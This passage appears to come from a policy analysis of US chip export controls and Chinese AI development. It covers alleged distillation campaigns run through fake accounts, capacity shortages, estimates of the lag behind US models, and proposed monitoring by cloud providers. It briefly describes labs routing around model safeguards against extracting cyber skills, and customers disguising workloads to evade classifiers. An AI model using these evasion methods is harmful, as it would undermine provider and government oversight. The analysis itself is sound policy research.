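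Anthropic attributed the February campaigns with "high confidence", mainly using IP addresses, request metadata and the infrastructure the requests came from. It traced DeepSeek's accounts to specific researchers and matched metadata from Moonshot's requests to the public profiles of senior Moonshot staff. It also compared the timing of MiniMax's campaign with the company's published plans. When Anthropic released a new model during that campaign, MiniMax redirected nearly half of its traffic to it within 24 hours. This is strong evidence that somebody was collecting answers systematically, but outsiders cannot check the attribution because Anthropic has not released the underlying records.

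Other organisations have made similar claims. Just Security reports that OpenAI told a House committee that DeepSeek employees had written code to obtain outputs from American models for distillation. Google also described distillation attempts on its Gemini model. Exame reports that on 8 September the FBI, the National Security Agency and the cybersecurity agency CISA named six Chinese developers. Their agreement adds some weight to the claims, but the companies share information about these campaigns with one another and with the government, so their accounts are not fully independent.

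According to The Insider's *Anthropic обнаружила 5380 фиктивных аккаунтов*, China's commerce ministry said accusations of industrial-scale distillation had no factual or legal basis and threatened to respond if Washington acted against Chinese AI companies. DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax had not replied to questions when Fox News' *Top AI firm alleges Chinese labs used 24K fake accounts* appeared in February.

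The developers' gains are much less certain than what they collected. Jacob Klein, Anthropic's head of threat intelligence, told Fox News that the gains were "meaningful" and "substantial" but that the company could not quantify them precisely. According to Just Security, the gains are also hard to measure from outside because they depend on the skill being copied, the model being trained and how well a laboratory uses the data.

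### The dispute over Kimi K3

Moonshot released Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026, and it came close to the best American models. Michael Kratsios, the White House's science and technology director, soon accused the company of distilling Anthropic's Fable to make it. The Insider's *Белый дом обвинил китайских создателей самой мощной открытой ИИ-модели Kimi K3* describes two other pieces of evidence. Users shared a screenshot in which K3 called itself Claude, and Ryan Greenblatt of the safety organisation Redwood Research found that it did so in a significant share of its answers.

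That result makes it at least very likely that Claude's text was in K3's training data, but it does not show how the text got there. Claude's answers are common on the public web, so a developer that collects web pages will pick some up without opening an account. Shen (2026) reports in *AI experts blast US claims of ‘IP theft’ by Moonshot’s Kimi K3* that researchers objected to the lack of evidence for the accusation and that some pointed to the model's technical innovations.

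The dates also make a large role for Fable less likely. The public could use it for three days in June before the Commerce Department's order, and then for about two weeks from 1 July until K3 appeared. Moonshot could have done some late fine-tuning in that time, but it could hardly have done the rest of the work on a model with 2.8 trillion weights. Anthropic's September report says Moonshot's forwarded requests went mostly to Opus models, and the only attempt on Fable it describes was by Zhipu. The evidence that Moonshot learned from Claude is much stronger than the evidence that it learned from Fable specifically.

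### Reuters' review of Chinese documents

Distillation also happens outside secret campaigns. Reuters reviewed more than 300 Chinese academic papers, patents, company disclosures, job advertisements and government documents, and concluded that distillation has moved from academic experiments into ordinary industrial use in China. It published the findings on 17 November 2026, and Khaleej Times carried the report as *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026).

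Research papers openly describe using OpenAI's models to produce training material for other models. In November 2024, researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University selected about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1, translated them with another OpenAI model and made 10,750 training examples in two languages for Alibaba's Qwen2.5-72B. In April 2025, Alibaba researchers used GPT-4 and GPT-4o to write training material in languages other than Chinese for smaller Qwen models. In a February 2026 paper, researchers from the same university and the delivery company Meituan used GPT-4o to plan how several agents should divide up programming problems, then trained a smaller model to do the planning.

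These projects are much smaller than the campaigns Anthropic describes, and they often used American models that were well behind the frontier. A former Alibaba engineer told Reuters that distillation makes economic sense because a company can pay once for a difficult answer and reuse it many times in training. The Chinese government encourages distillation as a way to put cheap models into factories, but its documents contain no instruction to copy American ones. The review is good evidence that the practice is widespread. It cannot show what share of Chinese progress comes from the practice, because papers and patents seldom record what would have happened without it.

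Reuters' sources disagree about how much distillation has helped Chinese models narrow the gap. A US official said Washington believes industrial-scale distillation is the main reason. Two people familiar with Chinese developers called it one factor among several, along with engineering, algorithms and data.

Distillation is not in itself illegal. American laboratories use it to make cheaper versions of their own models, and Elon Musk told a federal court that "generally all the AI companies" do it, according to Thorbecke. Anthropic's and OpenAI's terms restrict using their models' answers to train competing models, so a customer who does so may be breaking a contract. Opening accounts with false identities or stolen payment details is more serious. Just Security leaves open whether a model's outputs can be trade secrets and suggests that a charge of unauthorised access might fit the facts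 better.

Providers also have commercial reasons to stress the problem. Chinese models compete with theirs on price, and a reputation for being built on stolen work would hurt those models' sales. Semafor's *Anthropic accuses Chinese firms of distillation attacks* (2026) notes that Anthropic has consistently favoured export restrictions. Thorbecke finds it ironic that companies which trained on other people's writing without permission now object when someone learns from theirs. She also cites Zilan Qian of the Oxford China Policy Lab, who thinks the idea that every grey-market account in China serves distillation is overblown, since students and professors want the best tools too. These are reasons to be careful with Anthropic's policy conclusions, which go further than its records support, but they don't make its counts false.

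### How many chips 16 million exchanges need

By the earlier calculation, about 758 H100s, the limit under the remote access rule, could generate about 16 billion tokens a day with a model of 200 billion active weights. If the 16 million exchanges reported in February averaged 5,000 tokens each, they came to 80 billion tokens, which those chips could generate in about five days.

Training on the results takes even less. At 6 FLOP per active weight per token, training a student with 49 billion active weights, like DeepSeek's V4-Pro, on every token once would need 2.4 × 10<sup>22</sup> FLOP. The same 758 H100s could perform this in about 22 hours at 40% utilisation. The average length of an exchange is a guess, so the table also gives results for shorter and longer exchanges.

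| Exchanges | Tokens per exchange | Days to write them at the limit | Days to train on them at the limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 million | 1,000 | 1 | 0.2 |
| 16 million | 5,000 | 5 | 0.9 |
| 16 million | 20,000 | 20 | 3.6 |
| 190 million | 1,000 | 12 | 2.2 |
| 190 million | 5,000 | 59 | 11 |
| 190 million | 20,000 | 235 | 43 |

The time spent writing is probably overstated for the longest exchanges. When a model works on a large program, most of the tokens are code it takes as input, and chips process input much faster than they generate output.

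A control that counts chips would have trouble detecting this. The provider's chips generate the answers, and if they are in the United States, the remote access rule does not apply to them. Even if BIS counted a customer's share of the provider's capacity, Alibaba's campaign, the largest Anthropic has measured, would have stayed below the limit, assuming 5,000 tokens an exchange. It would have used about half of the limit on average over three months, and about 93% on its busiest day, when it reached nearly 3 million exchanges. A regulator who knew only the number of chips could not distinguish it from any other large customer.

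Price would not have stopped it either. If every token had been charged at Fable's output price of $50 per million, MiniMax's 13 million exchanges would have cost about $3.3 million, or about 2% of what the company spent on R&D compute in the first nine months of 2025. The actual bill was probably lower, because input tokens cost less and most of the campaigns used cheaper models than Fable.

Chips matter much more for other stages of development than for the copying itself. Pre-training V4-Pro took roughly 400 times as much compute as training on the 16 million exchanges would. A developer can skip pre-training by starting from another developer's open-weight model, but then it starts with that model's limits.

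Grading through an API can save chips directly. If the DeepTrans team had sent its attempts to an API for grading, it could have used the half of its chips that ran a judge model to train the student instead. According to Anthropic, DeepSeek used Claude as a grader. The saving is limited in practice because a provider would probably notice grading at large scale. DeepSeek's training system starts about three million environments a day, and grading one attempt in each would take as many requests as Alibaba sent at its peak.

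### Whether distillation strengthens the case for chip controls

Anthropic argues that distillation strengthens the case for export controls because collecting answers on a large scale requires advanced chips, so a chip shortage limits both a rival's own training and the amount it can distil. Just Security takes nearly the opposite view, that the controls are meant to preserve an American advantage in compute, which is worth less when a rival obtains the results of that compute through an API. Reuters also says that distillation could undercut the controls.

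The calculations above do not support Anthropic's premise about collection, because a developer needs few chips to send requests and not many to train on the answers. The premise is more convincing as a claim about what a developer can do with the answers afterwards. DeepSeek trained Qwen students of four sizes on the same 800,000 examples, and their AIME scores rose with size, from 28.9% at 1.5 billion weights to 55.5% at 7 billion, 69.7% at 14 billion and 72.6% at 32 billion. Larger students also take more chips to pre-train and to serve. But most of the improvement came by 14 billion weights, a size that a modest cluster can handle.

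Anthropic is more convincing when it says that people have misread China's progress. If a Chinese model is good partly because its developer copied an American one, its quality does not prove that engineers don't need advanced chips. The same reasoning applies to smuggling. The White House says Moonshot also acquired servers with Nvidia's restricted GB300 chips and used such chips in Thailand, and Just Security cites a senior official's claim that DeepSeek trained a model on smuggled chips. If both accusations are true, the quality of these companies' models is little evidence of how a laboratory would do with neither the chips nor the American models' answers.

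Much of the disagreement arises because each side considers a different part of the delay that chip controls cause. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a chip shortage would keep Chinese laboratories twelve months behind if they worked alone, and that distillation reduces this to seven. Just Security's argument is about the five months lost. Anthropic's is about the remaining seven, which could shrink further if Washington sold China more chips. Distillation would then be a good reason to think the controls achieve less than their designers hoped, but not to abandon them.

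To show that distillation *strengthens* the case, Anthropic would also have to establish that an extra restriction on chips delays a rival longer when the rival distils than when it does not. The results for larger students weakly support this. The low cost of copying a narrow skill is evidence against it, and nobody has measured the overall effect.

There is better evidence that controlling access affects imitation. Anthropic says it has seen no attempts to distil Mythos 5 or its predecessor, which only selected organisations can use. It also says Zhipu tried to extract Fable's cyber skills, gave up because the safeguards spoiled the results, and turned to Opus 4.6 and another American company's best model, whose safeguards Zhipu judged weaker.

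## Observed effects of chip limits on Chinese developers

A developer that cannot get training data from one American model can turn to another, but missing chips are harder to replace. A company short of chips has to serve fewer customers, train smaller models or wait longer between releases. Since 2025, Chinese developers have revealed much about which of these happens through their apologies, price lists and notices to subscribers.

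### Rationed service

The clearest early signs came from serving. Moonshot released Kimi K2 in July 2025 and admitted on X a few days later that the model was extremely slow. Mint's *China has top-flight AI models. But it is struggling to run them* reported that slowdowns, usage limits and dropped connections were becoming common in China, and concluded that chip restrictions had hurt serving most.

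Z.ai, as Zhipu calls itself abroad, also ran short of capacity when it released GLM-5 on 12 February 2026. It gave the model first to subscribers on its most expensive coding plan, then to the middle tier with limits at busy times, and to the cheapest tier only after the Spring Festival holiday. Z.ai apologised on 21 February and offered refunds, according to UDN's *陸AI大模型智譜就GLM Coding Plan出問題致歉 並推補償方案*. It had also raised prices by 30% in China and by more than 100% abroad, but the new plans still sold out quickly. The steeper rise abroad may mean that Z.ai preferred to turn away foreign customers first, or only that they would pay more.

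Z.ai later restricted the number of subscriptions, then reopened them on 31 July after adding capacity (吕, 2026, *扩建算力数据中心后，智谱GLM Coding Plan开放订阅*). By September, the price of the middle tier had risen from 149 yuan a month to 538 (Ma, 2026, *Chinese AI firm opens online store to sell coding subscriptions*). Some of the increase may pay for a newer model, but a price 3.6 times as high also keeps demand down.

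Moonshot stopped taking new subscribers on 19 July 2026, three days after it released Kimi K3. The Korea Times' *Kimi K3 developer suspends new subscriptions amid compute constraints* (2026) reports that demand had nearly reached Moonshot's capacity within 48 hours, and that many users found K3 noticeably slower than the best American models. *Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 suspends new subscriptions* (Liu and Zhang, 2026) reports that the company promised to devote all available computing resources to existing subscribers. Taken literally, this promise would have diverted chips from research, but the company probably meant only the chips it already used for serving.

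DeepSeek has rationed access mainly by price. When it launched V4 in April 2026, it charged up to 12 times as much for V4-Pro as for V4-Flash and blamed "constraints in high-end compute capacity". It expected the Pro price to fall sharply once Huawei shipped large numbers of its Ascend 950 systems in the second half of the year, according to *China's DeepSeek makes permanent 75% cut in V4-Pro AI model prices* (Sultan and Baptista, 2026). DeepSeek made the 75% cut permanent in May, earlier than expected, but did not say whether more Huawei chips had made it possible.

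The lower price did not last. DIGITIMES's *DeepSeek V4 introduces utility-style AI pricing* (2026) reported on 1 July that DeepSeek planned to double its API rates at peak hours. In August, DeepSeek released a better version of V4-Pro at $3.96 per million output tokens, according to The Indian Express' *DeepSeek launches V4 Pro at prices up to 14 times higher*. That was about four and a half times the May price and slightly above the launch price. DeepSeek had just taken outside investment for the first time, so it may simply have wanted more revenue. Peak pricing is better evidence of a chip shortage, because it moves work to hours when chips would otherwise be idle.

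Export controls probably explain why a Chinese developer with paying customers waiting cannot add capacity as fast as an American one. But a queue for a popular model does not prove that the controls caused it. Anthropic can buy any chip it can afford, and it too told its investors that demand exceeded its compute. Chinese companies also differ in how short of compute they are. Tencent extended a free trial of its own model, Hy3, the day after Moonshot closed its subscriptions.

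### Smaller training runs

Over the same period, Moonshot released a model about every six months: K2 in July 2025, K2.5 in January 2026 and K3 in July 2026. Any effect of a chip shortage on its training was not visible in the release dates.

Epoch AI's estimates suggest that Chinese developers train their models with much less compute than OpenAI does. It estimates that DeepSeek trained V3, released in December 2024, with 3.4 × 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP. For Kimi K2.5, released thirteen months later, it estimates 5.8 × 10<sup>24</sup>, with DeepSeek-V3.2 and Z.ai's GLM-4.7 in between. Its estimate for GPT-5, which is much less certain, is 6.6 × 10<sup>25</sup>, about eleven times as much as for K2.5. GPT-4, released in 2023, took an estimated 2.1 × 10<sup>25</sup>, more than three times as much as K2.5.

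These small runs were partly a choice, since mixture-of-experts models get more out of each operation. At 40% utilisation, 2,000 H100s could complete a run the size of K2.5's in about 85 days, and a company of Moonshot's standing could presumably rent more chips than that. But a final run uses only a minority of a developer's research compute, and the developer also needs chips for experiments and serving. A general shortage can therefore limit the size of the final run even when the company has enough chips for a larger one.

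DeepSeek's releases were less regular. V4, its first new architecture since V3 according to The Decoder's *As agentic AI pushes rivals to raise prices and cap usage*, came sixteen months after V3, with several models built on the old design in between. Two explanations for the delay to its next model circulated in the summer of 2025. Mint cited a report that DeepSeek was waiting to avoid the slow service that Moonshot's users had complained about. Semafor's *DeepSeek delays new model over Huawei chip failure* (2025) reported that the company had failed to train the model on Huawei chips, which officials had encouraged it to use. Both may be true. If the first is, a shortage of chips for serving can delay a release even when training has gone well.

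### The delays of November 2026

Reuters reported the first specific forecast of longer intervals, for two companies, on 26 November 2026. The Business Times carried the article as *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development*.

Z.ai had planned to release its next flagship, GLM-5.5, a model with roughly 3 trillion weights, in November but had not done so. One source partly attributed the delay to American companies' safeguards against distillation and said the remote access rule could push the release into the first quarter of 2027 or later.

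Moonshot rents its training compute and prefers overseas suppliers. According to a person who knows its operations, the company expects the gap between major releases to grow from the usual six months to twelve or more if it loses all its overseas compute, because capacity in China could not make up the shortfall. That person thought Kimi K4, due in January on the usual schedule, might not appear until the middle of 2027. Safeguards against distillation had also slowed Moonshot, and it had begun to collect answers from Google's and Meta's models instead.

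All of this comes from unnamed people, and neither company had responded to Reuters before it published. People close to a Chinese developer may also have reasons to stress the damage, since BIS was taking comments on the rule until January. More importantly, the rule had been in force for only a week. Data centres that already served Chinese customers had until 17 February 2027 to get a licence, so much of the overseas capacity was probably still running. The rule can hardly have made GLM-5.5 miss its November date. The sources say they had already seen the effect of the safeguards, but they were only forecasting the effect of the rule. Moonshot's forecast of a doubled interval also assumes a complete loss of access, which BIS may not impose.

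Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution distinguishes the two causes by the stage of development they affect. He told VOA, for *US curbs on overseas computing could delay flagship Chinese SI models* (2026), that safeguards against distillation would first affect post-training, and so the smaller releases between flagships, while limits on rented compute would affect the large pre-training runs that flagships need. This makes technical sense, but Z.ai's record so far fits it poorly. In the same week as the Reuters report, the company released GLM-5.4, an update built on an existing model with 750 billion weights, while the flagship was late partly because of the safeguards. Flagships also need post-training, and Z.ai may have been relying on American models' answers for it.

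Suppliers reacted faster than the rule required. Nvidia told its manufacturing partners to stop shipping servers to Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand, Reuters reported, citing the Financial Times. Moonshot also gave up a $150 million deal for Nvidia's Blackwell chips in an Indonesian data centre. At an assumed $4 per chip-hour, that sum would rent about 4,300 chips for a year, more than ten times the computing power the rule allows without a licence. If the deal was roughly that large, losing it would matter a great deal to a company whose latest runs needed a few thousand H100s.

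### Substitutes for restricted chips

Moonshot is looking for more rented chips in Europe. The rule applies there too, so it would be able to rent only from suppliers that get a licence, stay below the limit or fail to check their customers properly. Smuggling is another source of chips. Mint put the value of banned chips that entered China between April and July 2025 at $1 billion, which would be about 33,000 chips at an assumed price of $30,000 each.

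Licensed H200s would be the best legal substitute inside China, because they serve large models well and can also train them. BIS allows exports of up to half the American sales volume, but actual deliveries could be lower. Reuters' source on Moonshot did not think that everything available in China combined, which would include any H200s, could replace what the company rents abroad.

Huawei has the largest reported chip supply. It aimed to ship around 750,000 of its Ascend 950PR chips in 2026, according to The Tech Portal's *China’s DeepSeek permanently cuts prices of flagship V4-Pro AI model by 75%* (2026). Tencent, Alibaba and ByteDance were trying to buy them, while American controls on chipmaking equipment limited production. Z.ai has announced a data centre of about one gigawatt that uses only Chinese chips. At two kilowatts per chip, including servers and cooling, one gigawatt would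 power 500,000 chips, or two-thirds of Huawei's 2026 target. Z.ai was probably running only part of the site when it reopened subscriptions in July.

Chinese systems can make up for weaker chips by using more of them. Huawei's CloudMatrix 384 outperformed one of Nvidia's leading systems on some measures, according to SemiAnalysis, cited in Silicon UK's *Chinese Companies Showcase AI Advancements*. Huawei's system used 384 chips, while Nvidia's used 72. Adding chips works better for serving than for training, because a provider can run many separate copies of a model, and if one machine fails, only the requests on that machine are lost. In a large training run, thousands of chips have to stay synchronized for weeks, and a fault in one can stop them all.

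DeepSeek has worked hard to close that gap. At the end of September 2026, it published versions of several core software libraries for Huawei's chips. Shan and Patel (2026), in *The Huawei-DeepSeek Symbiosis*, describe an exchange in which Huawei gets a leading laboratory to show that its hardware works, and DeepSeek gets compute it cannot buy elsewhere. They expect DeepSeek to rely mainly on Huawei by 2028, or even 2027. Paul Triolo of the consulting firm DGA-Albright Stonebridge was more cautious, telling VOA that Chinese chipmakers still struggled to supply enough capacity for training, and that 2027 would show whether their systems could sustain long runs at close to Western performance.

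Better model designs reduce the number of chips a developer needs. With a million tokens of context, V4-Pro needs a tenth as much KV cache as V3.2, so each chip can hold many more long conversations. Z.ai claims that a new design lets GLM-5.4 match models with 2 to 3 trillion weights. The claim needs independent confirmation, but if it is right, the company could serve the same quality with about a third of the memory. American developers can copy published designs, so efficiency does not necessarily bring Chinese companies closer to the frontier.

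### Open weights and other companies' chips

A developer that publishes its weights does not need enough chips to serve everyone who wants the model, because other companies can run it on their own chips. Mint cited this as one explanation for Chinese developers' commitment to open releases, since a hosting company in New York can buy Nvidia chips that DeepSeek cannot.

By October 2026, 19 providers were selling access to the April version of V4-Pro, according to ModelIndex.ai's *DeepSeek V4 Pro 0423 API Pricing & Speed* (2026). Baidu charged $0.34 per million output tokens, less than a tenth of DeepSeek's August price for its improved version. Customers content with the older model could therefore avoid DeepSeek's capacity problem. Some of the hosts, including Baidu, are Chinese and draw on the same national supply of chips, so they reduce the load on DeepSeek but not the demand on China's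 chip supply.

K3 shows the limits of the method. When Moonshot closed its subscriptions, it had not yet published the weights, which it had promised for 27 July, so nobody else could take the overflow for the first eleven days. The model is also large. At 8 bits each, its 2.8 trillion weights take up 2.8 TB, so a host needs at least three machines with eight H200s each to serve it at all. A cloud company can easily provide that, but most individual users cannot.

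Open weights also cost the developer money. DeepSeek published V4 under the MIT licence, which lets anyone sell access to it without paying DeepSeek. Hosts therefore collect revenue that DeepSeek might have spent on chips for its next model. The hosts also cannot help with pre-training, since they start with a finished model.

Open weights limit what American chip controls can achieve, because Chinese models can spread without Chinese companies serving them. Ryan Fedasiuk of the American Enterprise Institute, quoted in The Korea Times, argues that denying Chinese laboratories and cloud providers high-end hardware weakens their ability to serve AI "directly" to the world. A host in Europe or the United States can still serve the same open-weight models on chips that no export rule restricts. The controls would then deprive Moonshot of income and user data without stopping the spread of K3.

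### Estimates of the lag

Another way to look for an effect is to measure how far Chinese models trail American ones. Estimates range from about three months to more than a year. The table includes three estimates from the Commerce Department's testing centre (CAISI), two averages from Epoch AI, and cybersecurity figures from the UK's AISI, which Clark (2026) quotes in *Import AI 465*.

| Who estimated it | What they compared | Lag |
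|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek, April 2026 | V4-Pro with the best closed models, in reasoning | 3 to 6 months |
| CAISI, May 2026 | V4-Pro with American models, in five fields | About 8 months |
| CAISI, July 2026 | GLM-5.2 with American models, overall | About 6 months |
| CAISI, July 2026 | GLM-5.2 with American models, in cybersecurity | About 4 months |
| AISI, July 2026 | GLM-5.2 and V4-Pro with closed models, in cybersecurity | 4 to 7 months |
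| Epoch AI | Best Chinese with best American models since 2023 | 7 months on average, from 4 to 14 |
| Epoch AI | Best open-weight with best closed models since January 2026 | 4 months on average |

Much of the difference comes from the choice of tests. CAISI (2026) found that V4-Pro looked about as good as American models two months older on the benchmarks DeepSeek chose to report. On CAISI's own set, which included tests that no developer could have trained on, it performed like GPT-5, which was eight months older. On one set of competition mathematics problems, V4-Pro scored 97% and GPT-5.5 scored 100%. On a private test of rewriting programs in another language, the scores were 44% and 78%. An average that gives more weight to nearly solved tests will show a smaller lag.

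CAISI combines its tests with a method from school examinations. It assigns each model an ability θ and each task a difficulty δ, and chooses the values that best fit the results under this formula:

chance of success = 1 / (1 + e<sup>−(θ − δ)</sup>)

CAISI converts each model's ability to a scale on which a 400-point lead means ten times the odds of solving a task. GPT-5.5 scored 1,260 and V4-Pro 800, so GPT-5.5 had about 14 times the odds. On a task that V4-Pro solves half the time, GPT-5.5 would succeed about 93% of the time. CAISI estimates the lag in months by comparing these abilities with those of earlier American models. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) uses the same method and shows how much the lag can vary by field for a single model.

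Epoch's seven-month average lag compares countries and goes back to 2023, while its four-month average compares open models with closed ones, whatever their nationality, and covers only 2026. Neither average measures the lag of a single model, and a lag can also depend on which models are compared. Kimi K2.6, released in April 2026, scored 151.6 on Epoch's index. It came out five months after Gemini 3 Pro, an American model that scored higher, and eight and a half months after GPT-5, which scored slightly lower. The confidence interval for Kimi's score, 148 to 159, includes the scores of both GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, so a difference of a few months between lag estimates means little.

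Kimi K3 sharpened the disagreement. It beat Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol in user ratings of front-end coding, which Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) contrasts with earlier estimates of a six-to-twelve-month lag. In *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, the pseudonymous blogger scaling01 points out that GPT-5.6 Sol was only a week old at the time and Fable 5 about five weeks old, but does not take the benchmarks at face value.

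The government tests of K3 found a large gap between it and the best American models, though they covered only cybersecurity and did not estimate the lag in months. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports that K3 completed an average of 17 steps of a 32-step simulated attack, compared with 28.5 for the best American models. K3 never achieved the most serious kind of exploit in 41 attempts, while those models achieved it in 20 on average. Mowshowitz, in *On Kimi K3*, puts the model at least four months behind overall, with six as his best guess, and thinks its pre-training lags further than its post-training. This is a commentator's judgement, but a larger lag in pre-training is what one would expect from a company that was short of chips for pre-training and could learn from American models' answers in post-training.

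None of these estimates measures how many people a developer can serve, so a developer could match the frontier on every test in the table and still be unable to accept new subscribers. CAISI, for example, downloaded GLM-5.2 and ran it on its own cloud servers, with H200s and newer Nvidia chips, so the slow service and sold-out plans that Z.ai's customers complained about did not affect the result.

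### Delay, serving and substitution

One view consistent with the record is that the controls limit Chinese developers only after a delay. Developers have continued to work with chips bought before each rule, smuggled chips and rented ones, so the effect would appear only as those sources closed or the chips aged. This view predicts late flagship models in 2027, a growing difference in training compute and a widening lag. Moonshot's reported expectations fit these predictions but have not yet been tested. The view is hard to disprove if its supporters can always postpone the date. It would be much weaker if K4 arrived in January on a par with the best American models, after Moonshot had lost its overseas chips.

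The controls may instead mainly limit serving. Developers would then keep releasing good models on time but limit subscriptions and raise prices after each launch, and foreign hosts would serve much of the demand. This view fits Moonshot and Z.ai from July 2025 to July 2026 better than the others. A company needs a fixed amount of compute to train a model of a given size, but demand for serving grows with its success, so a shortage appears first in serving. The view's weakness is that the shortage also constrained training, though less visibly, by making runs smaller, and nobody knows how good K2 or V4 would have been with ten times the compute.

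*China's Z.ai and America's Self-Defeating AI Strategy*, an August 2025 opinion article in the Hindustan Times, argued that the controls push Chinese companies to develop their own chips, which then fill the gap. If so, delays should be temporary, Chinese chips should take over serving and then training, and prices should fall as supply grows. Huawei's role in V4 and Z.ai's new data centre support the first part of the argument. But the article's main example, GLM-4.5, ran on eight H20s, which are American chips, and DeepSeek raised its prices in August, although it had expected Huawei's new systems to lower them. Chan expects the lag to widen in the near term and China's dependence on foreign chips to fall later, so the delay and substitution views could both be right, at different times. He proposes judging Chinese models by their performance when trained entirely on domestic chips.

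Differences between companies in 2027 should help show whether Chinese developers are held back more by the loss of rented compute or by safeguards against distillation. According to Triolo, Moonshot and Alibaba depend most on overseas data centres, while DeepSeek and Z.ai have worked with Huawei for longer. If the loss of rented compute is the main problem, Moonshot and Alibaba should fall further behind schedule than DeepSeek. If the safeguards matter more, DeepSeek should slow down as well, since Anthropic counted 12 million exchanges from it in two weeks.

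## Analyses of measures that would reach serving

The chip limits that slowed Moonshot and Z.ai restrict serving only because they restrict every use of chips. To limit serving alone, or a laboratory's internal research agents, a government would need someone to count customers, chip-hours, tokens or agents. Researchers have proposed measures of each kind, most of them adapted from designs for overseeing training.

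### Customer checks by cloud providers

Heim and Egan (2023), in *Accessing Controlled AI Chips via Infrastructure-as-a-Service (IaaS)*, advised BIS against barring Chinese customers from renting chips, since the government could have rentals cut off later if the risks grew. They wanted cloud companies to identify any customer with enough compute for a training run of 10<sup>26</sup> operations, along with its owners and key staff, as banks do under know-your-customer (KYC) rules. They estimated that such a run would take at least 48,000 H100s for 60 days and cost at least $350 million. Above that level, only organisations that BIS restricts by name on its Entity List would lose access.

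That threshold would catch very little serving. The 48,000 chips would run for 69 million chip-hours, and DeepSeek's whole service in early 2025 would have taken more than four years to use that many. Heim and Egan's other proposal, which would have cloud companies report every six months how much compute they had rented to each region, would reach further. A rise in rentals to China could mean that developers were splitting up large training runs, or that they had moved smaller jobs abroad to free their own chips for training. Serving is well suited to being moved abroad. Because the reports would give only totals, they would not show why rentals had risen.

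*Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024) proposes a larger role for cloud companies, which would also check what customers were doing and cut off those who broke the rules. The proposal covers laboratories that run their own data centres, so that a developer could not escape the rules by calling its use internal. It excludes companies that sell access to ready-made models. An API provider would therefore come under the scheme as a user of chips, but its customers would not.

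In early 2024 the Commerce Department proposed requiring American cloud companies to identify foreign customers and report those training very large models. President Trump revoked the executive order behind the proposal in January 2025, although Caputo noted soon afterwards that many of the rules the order called for would remain in place until agencies rescinded them. BIS's remote access rule of November 2026 also relies on customer checks, but it requires a licence at 758 H100s, about a sixtieth of the cluster that Heim and Egan had in mind. It applies to every company headquartered in a listed country, which is close to the broad restriction they advised against.

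### Caps on a customer's total compute

A cap would limit how much compute a customer could use, whoever the customer was. The provider would multiply the number of chips by their peak speed and the hours rented to get what Heim and colleagues call a theoretical compute budget, the most that any single job could have used. The provider can calculate this from billing records, which customers would struggle to falsify. Heim and Egan suggest warnings when a customer reaches 50% and 80% of a threshold.

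A cap would cover serving, experiments and agents alike, so no one would have to tell them apart. It would also account for how long chips are used, which the remote access rule does not. But a cap on rentals would miss chips the customer owned, and a customer who reached the cap could go to another provider. Because a developer could train a model partly with one provider and continue with the next, Heim and colleagues want providers to record the rate of use as well as the total.

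### Telling training from inference

A rule that treated training and serving differently would require the provider to tell them apart. Heim and Egan list signs it could look for without opening the customer's files. In a large training run, thousands of chips do the same operations at the same time and exchange updates at regular intervals, with little traffic to the outside world. A serving cluster consists of many small groups of chips, each running its own copy of the model. It sends a constant stream of short replies to many internet addresses, and its activity usually drops at night.

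Software can learn such patterns. Heim and colleagues cite classifiers that reached 95% accuracy on a dataset of more than 3,000 jobs from an MIT supercomputer. But those classifiers sorted AI jobs by model design, across ten designs, and did not separate training from inference. The researchers had also run most of the jobs themselves, on a few types of hardware.

Even 95% accuracy might not be good enough. Suppose a provider has 1,000 large customers, and 20 of them are doing something it must report. A classifier that is 95% accurate for both groups will flag 19 of the 20, but also 49 of the other 980. Heim and colleagues therefore propose that customers declare what they are doing, that software check the declarations, and that staff investigate doubtful cases.

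Customers can also disguise their work, for example by changing its timing or network traffic, though this would probably slow it down. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) reports that nobody has systematically tested classifiers against customers who do this.

### A customer with 500 H100s for three months

Suppose a provider sees a customer use 500 H100s steadily for 90 days and bills for 1.08 million chip-hours. At 40% utilisation, the chips could have done about 1.5 × 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP of training, a little under half of what Epoch AI estimates DeepSeek-V3 took. Even running constantly at their 8-bit peak, they could have done only 7.7 × 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP, so the provider can be sure that these chips alone did not train a model past the EU's threshold of 10<sup>25</sup> in that time. The same chips could instead have run about 2,500 continuous streams of the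 example model with 200 billion active weights. At 7.9 million TPP, the customer is below the limit in the remote access rule.

The next table gives the patterns the provider might expect. The first two columns of patterns mostly follow Heim and Egan's list. Heim and Egan did not cover agents separately, so the last column is an inference from how agents work.

| Signal | One large training run | Serving the public | Research agents |
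|---|---|---|---|
| Power | High, with irregular interruptions | Rises and falls with demand | Steady if the agents always have work |
| Traffic between machines | Heavy and regular, across all 500 chips | Mostly within small groups | Mostly within small groups |
| Traffic to the outside | Little | Short replies to many addresses | Requests to tools and to the customer's own servers |
| Time of day | No daily pattern | Quieter at night | No daily pattern, or one that follows staff hours |

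Steady use suggests something other than an ordinary chatbot with users in one region. It does not rule out serving, because use is flatter when customers are spread around the world, and a company can also fill quiet hours with other work, as DeepSeek did by using spare chips at night for research and training. Power readings are the least helpful measure. BLOOM's training drew about 3,600 kWh a day, according to Ansari, which is an average of 150 kilowatts. A provider could easily notice a load of that size, but climate simulations can produce one too, and Ansari found no published study of how often power readings lead to false alarms.

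Network traffic is more useful. If all 500 chips exchange data in regular bursts for weeks, the customer is almost certainly training one model. If the chips work in small groups, the customer is probably doing inference. Traffic to many outside addresses would then suggest public users. Traffic to only a few could come from research agents, a company producing training data, or a business service that sends all its requests through one gateway.

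Reinforcement learning would make it even harder to tell training from serving, because a model generating attempts looks like a model being served. If the model were learning to use tools, its attempts would look almost exactly like the work of research agents.

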